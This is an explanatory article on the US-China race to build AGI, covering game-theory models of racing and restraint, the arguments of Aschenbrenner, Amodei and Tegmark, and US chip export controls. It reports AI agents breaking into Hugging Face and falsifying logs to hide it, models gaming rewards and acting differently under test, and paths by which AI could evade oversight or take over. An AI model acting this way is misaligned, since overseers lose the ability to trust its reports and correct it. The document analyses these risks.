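# The race between nations to build artificial general intelligence, and the argument that the builders must coordinate

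## Who is building AGI and what a race means

The AGI race is a contest, real or supposed, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The main contestants are American and Chinese companies, backed by their governments. Many American officials and company heads believe the United States must build AGI before China does, because the first country to build it might gain a permanent lead. Opponents of racing, among them the physicist Max Tegmark, argue that a system built in haste could escape its builder's control, in which case no country would win. They want the builders to agree on limits. Other critics doubt that China is racing to build AGI.

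### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar for AGI at the level of the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it lower, at the level of a well-educated adult, and measures AI with tests that psychologists developed for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human yardsticks, arguing that human cognition is not general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Two governments racing to build AGI could disagree about whether anyone has built it if they use different yardsticks. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers already believe AGI has arrived, while many expect it within a decade.

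Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They think it could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that do AI research could help build successors that are even better at it. The US government, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA.

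Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China. It reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it excludes lesser accidents. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters. OpenAI contained the agents, so this temporary failure of control does not meet the definition.

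In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish two paths to loss of control. On the active path, a system evades or resists human oversight. On the passive path, people hand so many decisions to AI, or such opaque ones, that oversight stops being practical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts both as loss of control. Uuk and colleagues give competitive pressure as one reason for the passive handover. A state might gradually surrender control because it fears that a rival that delegates more will move faster.

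Losing control of an AGI is a different problem from the wrong people controlling it. An American AGI that obeyed the US government perfectly would still alarm the Chinese government, even though no one had lost control of it.

### The builders and their governments

In the United States, the leading companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, they include Alibaba, ByteDance and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The preprint treats the race as a contest between two states because so much of the necessary computing power and talent is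 concentrated in so few places. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports.

Chips give the US government its most direct leverage over China. Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Since October 2022 the US has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has changed the terms several times. The Chinese government has put money into its own chip industry. The dependence on Taiwan adds a danger, because the island's disputed status already raises fears of a war between the US and China, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make those fears worse.

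Private investors and company revenue pay for most of the American work. Chinese companies also spend their own money, and they receive additional funding from state investment funds and local subsidies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, and many providers must register with the regulator before they launch. The rules deal mainly with content, but they also give the Chinese state a way to influence what its companies release.

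### Three contests under one name

People use "race" to describe several contests with different competitors and prizes. Companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, and would do so even if only one country had an AI industry. States compete for power and security. Armed forces compete over uses of AI that already exists, such as drones that recognise targets. Rendall and colleagues observe that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about this "narrow" AI, which works only within a specific domain. The military contest over narrow AI has no finish line, since an army can gain from better drones every year, and one that falls six months behind can usually still recover.

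Coordination is easier when some authority can bind all the competitors. A government can bind every company on its territory with a single law, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying. No authority can do that for the United States and China. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which much later writing about arms races draws on, starts from the premise that states with no sovereign above them may fail to reach goals they know they share.

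Arguments often shift between the race among companies and the race among nations. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's roadmap and objected that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, recount the exchange. But the roadmap is evidence of what Alibaba intends, not of whether the Chinese state seeks AGI. Similarly, in America, Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, has stressed the importance of steps that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals, a policy that would also suit Meta.

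### How to read a payoff table

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In an example from Roussel and colleagues, two friends prefer different coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is therefore an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which one they will reach.

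In the tables below, two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers rank the four outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with A's number first.

### The prisoner's dilemma

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by holding back. Both racing is the only equilibrium. Promises alone don't change this, because a state that fully believed its rival's promise to hold back would still do better by racing.

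In this game, restraint needs to be enforced. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and sanctions take 2 points from any state that races, racing alone yields 1, less than the 2 from joint restraint. Racing against a racer yields −1, less than the 0 from holding back. Both states therefore hold back without having to trust each other. The remaining problem is who would impose the penalty and how they would know when to do so. Repetition can also encourage restraint. Jervis notes that defection is no longer the only rational answer if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely. This helps less if the first AGI might settle the contest for good.

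### The trust game

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the top two outcomes have changed places, so each state now prefers joint restraint to a race that it wins. The game's older name, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau that Jervis retells. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

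Both states holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. A does better to hold back when 3*p* > *p* + 1, which means when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0, holding back is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4, and the threshold rises to five sixths. A still likes joint restraint best, but it will race unless it is nearly sure that B will hold back, just as a hunter who will starve without a meal today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind arms competition between states that would rather avoid it.

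Diplomacy here means reassurance, either by raising *p* or by making misplaced trust less disastrous. Inspection helps because it reassures a partner who has no wish to cheat. Jervis also recommends splitting a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see what the other did before it risks more.

### Chicken

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
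| **A races** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that a race by both states is worse than being left behind. A government would rank them this way if it thought a head-to-head race would very probably end in loss of control. The table has two equilibria, and in each of them one state races and the other gives way.

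Each side wants the other to give way, so diplomacy depends on signalling. Jervis lists tactics such as binding oneself in advance or pretending not to understand the situation. These tactics work only until both sides use them, and they make public statements hard to interpret. President Trump's insistence that the United States leads China and will go on leading might express a real preference for racing, but a president who privately dreaded a race and wanted Beijing to give way first could sensibly say the same.

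The driving analogy fits AI imperfectly, because one driver who swerves saves both, while a state that leaves the race escapes loss of control only if its remaining rival takes enough care. As Roussel and colleagues stress, an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer and everyone else.

### The security dilemma

The tables take each side's expectations as given. Jervis's article explains how states that want only to be safe can come to expect worse of each other. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself more secure make other states less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but a state can seldom, if ever, arm itself so harmlessly.

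He illustrates this with Cold War missiles. A land-based intercontinental missile could strike back at an attacker's cities or destroy the other side's missiles before launch. When the United States or the Soviet Union bought more of them as a precaution, its rival could not tell whether it was preparing a first strike. The rival's own missiles were in fact less safe than before, so it had a reason to buy more too. Missiles on submarines did not have this effect. They were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use against other submarines, so either side could add more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

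Jervis concluded that the dilemma is at its worst, "doubly dangerous", when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two look hard to tell apart. A data centre that trains a model for medical research resembles one that trains a model for cyberattack, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Some analysts they cite fear that it could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from doing so.

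In a trust game, the dilemma lowers *p*, each side's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back. When A speeds up for its own safety, B's estimate falls. Once it falls below the threshold, B races, and A takes this as proof that it was right to speed up.

### Which game are the builders in?

A government that makes threats in a trust game may frighten a willing partner into racing, while one that offers only reassurance in a prisoner's dilemma invites exploitation. Although Jervis stresses misplaced fear, he gives the British treatment of Hitler as an example of the second error, in which British leaders mistook an aggressor for an insecure power with limited grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began.

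Calling the competition a race does not establish how each state values the possible outcomes. A state's preference between winning the race and neither side running it depends on how much it would gain by arriving first. Its preference between coming second and both sides racing flat out depends on how bad a head-to-head race would be, including how likely it would be to end in a loss of control. Washington and Beijing may not rank the outcomes alike. People who agree about what today's AI can do may therefore still disagree about policy, because they value these outcomes differently.

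## The case for getting there first

Supporters of the race think that building AGI first would be very valuable and that coming second could be a disaster. They argue that AGI may give one state power over all the others, that China will go on building it whatever the United States does, and that an authoritarian winner would be worse for the world than a democratic one. Many of them also fear losing control of AI, but they argue that a large lead makes development safer, because a country far ahead of its rivals can stop and test its systems without losing its lead.

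### From a technical lead to a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claims that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University, so he has a financial stake in the boom he predicted.

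*Summary of Situational Awareness* describes Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later. Superintelligence would then speed up every other branch of science and technology, including weapons. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces with stealth aircraft and precision weapons destroyed much of a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers of their own. That technological gap took decades to develop, but if AI squeezed decades of research into a few years, a short lead in AI could become a similar gap in weapons.

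Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that AI which helps to build better AI could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A few weeks later, he told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that having many "incredibly smart entities" that can control anything virtual would bring great power.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks this step is asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the leader must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should stop mattering. The Gulf War supports his doubt. The coalition had thousands of aircraft as well as better designs, and it took about five months to move its forces into place. A state with a much better missile design would still have to build the missiles, and its rival would see it doing so.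 Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could speed up factories too, but his argument then depends on a second forecast, about how fast industry can change.

Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that AI remains controllable, as Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism on that point. Tegmark bases his reply on the same assumption.

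### A rival that keeps going

When the American Enterprise Institute answered the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, it warned that a halt by the United States alone would give China an advantage. Even Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while the other side races.

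This objection does not rule out a halt by both countries. To reject that too, supporters of the race need to show that China would refuse or cheat, or that a joint halt would be a mistake even if China complied. Amodei makes a version of both claims. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

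Aschenbrenner fears that if China built superintelligence first, it might establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. Earlier dictators depended on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order. A government with obedient AI could replace those people and watch everyone else, so it might never fall. Unlike other defeats in international politics, this one might leave no hope of recovery.

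The same technology could remove the same check on an American president. A supporter of the race can reasonably answer that elections, courts and a free press make abuse less likely in a democracy. That doesn't show that a democratic winner would be safe, and how far it justifies racing depends on how much the race adds to the risk of losing control of the technology.

### The entente and the Manhattan Project

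In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain clear military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the offer was better for them than competing. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

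The strategy needs only a temporary lead, provided the coalition uses it well. But it requires the Chinese government to accept military inferiority before knowing how the coalition would then treat it. A government in that position has a strong reason to speed up its own AI development while it still can.

A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed public spending to secure an American lead. It asked Congress to set up its Manhattan-style programme by giving the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI orders the highest priority with suppliers. The Commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most definitions set a lower bar, so its programme would have aimed at something closer to superintelligence.

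### What the Trump administration wants to win

Winning the race has been the stated aim of American policy since President Trump returned to office. A January 2025 executive order set the goal of global AI dominance, and the White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that when Trump was asked in September 2026 to help slow AI down, he said the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he called the efforts to slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead.

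Trump repeated this position in China, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He described AI as "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He said his government opposed any form of "globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to stifle the technology. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him claiming that the United States leads the world in "superintelligence".

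The administration uses that word for AI in general, so Trump was not claiming that AI far beyond human ability had been built. He focused on prosperity and growth. Aschenbrenner and the Commission have a specific endpoint in mind, while the president seems to want the United States to stay ahead indefinitely, which would leave no obvious point at which to slow down.

### Slowing down without falling behind

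Amodei changed his emphasis in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that July had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by infecting machines and controlling them remotely.

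Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those behaviours directly. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety work.

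His plan has three parts, which need not happen in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

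Like the entente, the plan is meant to preserve the American lead. Amodei insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants stronger protection against the theft of models and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Slower development at home shrinks the lead, and the restrictions on China are meant to make up for that.

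Officials and state media in Beijing concentrated on the restrictions. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", and remarks that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering and said all parties should work together. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

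Xiang's description is accurate, whatever one thinks of the policy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the practical difficulty with the Associated Press. If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of advanced AI and also restricts its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Beijing cannot easily distinguish controls that buy time for safety from controls that keep China weak, and Amodei intends his to do both. In a trust game, such controls make China think America is less likely to hold back.

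### Chips as the lever

Export controls suit this strategy because chips are physical goods that few companies can make. Ideas and methods are much harder for a government to control because they spread through papers, staff and the models themselves. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid wasting it.

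The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*. Yet Chinese models remain close to the best American ones. Anthropic blames smuggled chips and the use of American chips in foreign data centres, among other things. Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip, which many people concluded when DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost. Amodei replied that costs had been falling across the industry for years and that export controls now mattered even more. If every chip yields more intelligence, the side with more chips gains more from the improvement.

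The foreign data centres were a large gap in the controls. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that American law already required licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rent their computing power to a customer in China, who could then train a model without any chips entering the country.

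On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips must get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. xAI's Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s.

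The threshold applies to the computing power at one data centre or across several that share work. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (Katten, 2026) reports that the rule also covers firms that train models on behalf of companies from restricted countries, and that it presumes suppliers know of a forbidden use if a data centre will not identify its customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, because the government thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. American companies can avoid this requirement by reporting on their operations.

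A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres. This would be of limited use for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips in constant contact, but would work better for running a finished one. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many they grant. The administration has a mixed record on that. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Dubach counts looser export controls among the events that do not fit Aschenbrenner's forecast, which assumed that Washington would treat AI as a matter of national survival.

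### How long a lead would have to last

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if democracies deny chips to authoritarian states for a few years, they gain enough of a lead to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in a November sequel that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He wants a year or two for safety work, and a lead of that size would provide one year at most.

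Suppose America leads by nine months and slows to half its usual speed, while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. In that time America makes progress that would have taken nine months at its usual speed, so it gains nine months for safety work, the same length as its lead. If chip controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, the lead would shrink half as fast and last 36 months, which would give America 18 extra months for safety work, twice as many as without the controls.

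The real figures could be better or worse. If Chinese developers learn much from American models, through distillation or other means, they will slow down when the Americans do, and caution will reduce the American lead by less than estimated. China's own chipmakers might also improve faster because the controls guarantee them customers. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems would make any estimate less reliable, since a six-month lead might become a huge difference in capability but would still give researchers only six months to test a system.

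No single company holds the lead over China, however long that lead is. The leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei also notes, so a company that slowed down by the full length of the national lead would first fall behind an American competitor. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei described even that as "very substantial". Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

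Amodei therefore wants Congress to bind all the leading companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his sequel proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, and regulators with the power to block training or release. He would base the limits on capability rather than computing power. A model past a certain level could go no further until its safeguards had improved to match, but he does not say what those levels should be. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, and he presents the company's measures as experiments that it may change.

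The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy makes the problem worse, because racing to set an example of responsible behaviour pushes other companies to race too. He adds that a company can set the same example from second place. Amodei's proposed law would answer part of this objection by slowing Anthropic's rivals along with Anthropic, but Congress would have to pass it under a president who opposes anything that would "stifle" AI.

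A government with a secure lead would also have to want to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned the Germans had given up, and almost none of his colleagues followed him. By then the war with Japan and the expected rivalry with the Soviet Union had given the project's leaders other reasons to carry on.

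## The case that no nation can win the race

Max Tegmark thinks supporters of the race are wrong to assume that whoever builds AGI first will control it. A government whose AGI escaped control would gain no power over its rivals and could lose power over its own country. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies and to want its rivals to do the same. Several scholars have since argued against racing from weaker premises, and their versions are easier to defend.

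### An arms race and a suicide race

Tegmark argued that no nation can win the race in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against Amodei's entente strategy. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line. He thinks the competition to build AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

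Tegmark says his argument holds whenever AGI arrives, as long as it arrives before anyone knows how to control it. The forecasts he cites range from a few years to much longer. Engineers built aeroplanes long before they could build a mechanical bird, and he thinks they are likewise building thinking machines without first understanding the brain.

Researchers have two broad ways to make such a machine safe. They can try to control it even though it is smarter than they are, for instance by proving mathematically what it can and cannot do. Or they can align it by giving it goals that serve humanity and last as it improves itself. Tegmark thinks most of what companies call alignment does neither. It trains a language model not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

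Some later evidence supports him. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to obtain rewards, and others that can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, though none of this proves that control is impossible.

Tegmark also challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claimed to have a secret plan, he would call that a lie, because a company with a plan would want its rivals to have it too, in case one of them won the race. This argument is hasty, because a company that expects to win has less reason to share, and one with a partial solution may withhold it for commercial reasons.

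Tegmark's next premise is that an uncontrolled AGI would overpower its builder. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan-style programme, he replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could quickly improve and copy itself. The country's financial and nuclear systems would have little protection against it.

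The reply overstates how far experts agree. Tegmark writes that the leading experts accept that nobody can predict or control such a system, and he points to a 2023 warning whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can sign that statement and still expect to keep control of the system, as Amodei does.

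Amodei and Aschenbrenner both agree with Tegmark that AI smarter than people could take over. They predict that its builders will prevent this, and he predicts that they won't. If he is right, the payoffs look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A state never gains by racing in this table. If B holds back, A ruins a good outcome by racing, and if B races, A gets 0 whatever it does. In the ordinary trust game, A had to be fairly confident that B would hold back before doing so itself, because being left behind was worse than both states racing. Here it is no worse, so A should hold back if there is any chance that B will too. But the zeros are correct only if the first builder is certain to lose control. If it might keep control, racing alone is worth something again, and states again have reason to fear being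 left behind.

### Restraint without goodwill

Tegmark thinks no government should want an AGI that it can't control. He thinks this makes AGI different from most arms control, in which each side gives up something it would like to have. "They like their power," he said of China's leaders at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. He asked why they would let a Chinese company build something that would take it away, and he expected Washington to reason the same way.

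He also predicted that the United States and China would each set safety standards for their own AI companies, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. The two would then worry about other countries, such as North Korea, and press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium on AGI until someone had solved the control problem. In an interview reported in Davies's *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, he said the United States should adopt standards "not to appease China" but for its own purposes. Neither country would have to trust the other during the first stage, since each would be protecting itself from its own companies.

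Tegmark supports this with a story about Elon Musk, who met senior officials in Beijing in 2023. Musk said he warned them that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in place of the Communist Party, and that the warning made an impression. After the trip he said that China would start to regulate AI. Its content rules for generative AI took effect that August, but regulators had published a draft in April, before his visit. The story is some evidence that Chinese leaders will listen to the argument, though it relies on Musk's own account of the meetings.

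Events in the United States have so far gone against the forecast. Tegmark told Davies that much would depend on whether Trump listened to Musk, who had supported a proposed AI safety law in California, or to opponents of regulation. Two years later, Trump was still promising to let nothing stifle AI.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a government that fears losing power to a company's AGI could take over the project and run it under tighter security instead of forbidding it. Officials who distrust companies may still trust themselves, so self-interest leads them to restraint only if they also doubt that their own scientists could keep control.

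### Tool AI

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark urges governments to go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include AI for medical research and self-driving cars. He also includes today's military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of it. He expects such tools to provide almost everything people hope to get from AI, and thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

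Under his scheme, a company would have to show that its product was safe before selling it, and more dangerous products would need stronger evidence. He cites jet engines, with a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, with a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. An AGI developer would have to supply a comparable figure. Rules for the most dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering that could cause a pandemic, cover research as well as finished products, and he would treat potentially uncontrollable AGI the same way. Until a company met the standard, its AGI would be like an unapproved drug. The profits from approval would give companies a strong reason to work on control.

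Unlike a jet engine, an AGI may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate a failure rate for such a system, so at present the standard would amount to a ban on AGI. Tegmark is comfortable with that, but a company or government that expects to control AGI would see it as a large sacrifice.

The boundary is also hard to draw. Tegmark defines a tool by whether people can control it, so an AI agent that works alone for days could still be a tool. But a controllable agent that is very good at programming might help someone build an uncontrollable one. Tegmark accepts that regulators would have to restrict the most capable assistants as well. Each new restriction takes away something useful, which weakens the claim that countries would lose little by giving up AGI.

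### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, the conditions for lifting the prohibition are scientific agreement on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". The Statement sets no time limit, unlike the institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

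It also allows AGI that falls short of superintelligence, which makes it a looser demand than Tegmark's. He expects an AGI to improve itself very quickly, so he would probably not consider it safe to stop at AGI.

The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Roussel and colleagues add that 64% of Americans polled by the institute thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll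 supported this result.

The Statement shows that the idea has support well beyond AI researchers. It doesn't explain who would enforce a prohibition, or how the United States would know that China was complying. The American Enterprise Institute's objection to a one-sided halt depends on those questions.

### A lead that invites attack

Tegmark's argument fails if AGI turns out to be easy to control. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely loss of control is. They accept two beliefs that they think anyone who favours a race must hold: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. They argue that if both are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

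The first danger is war. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons would leave the rival defenceless, so the rival would have to act before its builders finished. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, gambling that the response would stop short of nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this:

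- The rival doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the second belief.
- The leader keeps its project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- The rival thinks it can still win, which requires a close race that the leader might lose.

On these assumptions, a rival has the strongest reason to attack when it has fallen far behind. This complicates the case Aschenbrenner and Amodei make for a large lead, which is that it would allow time for safety work.

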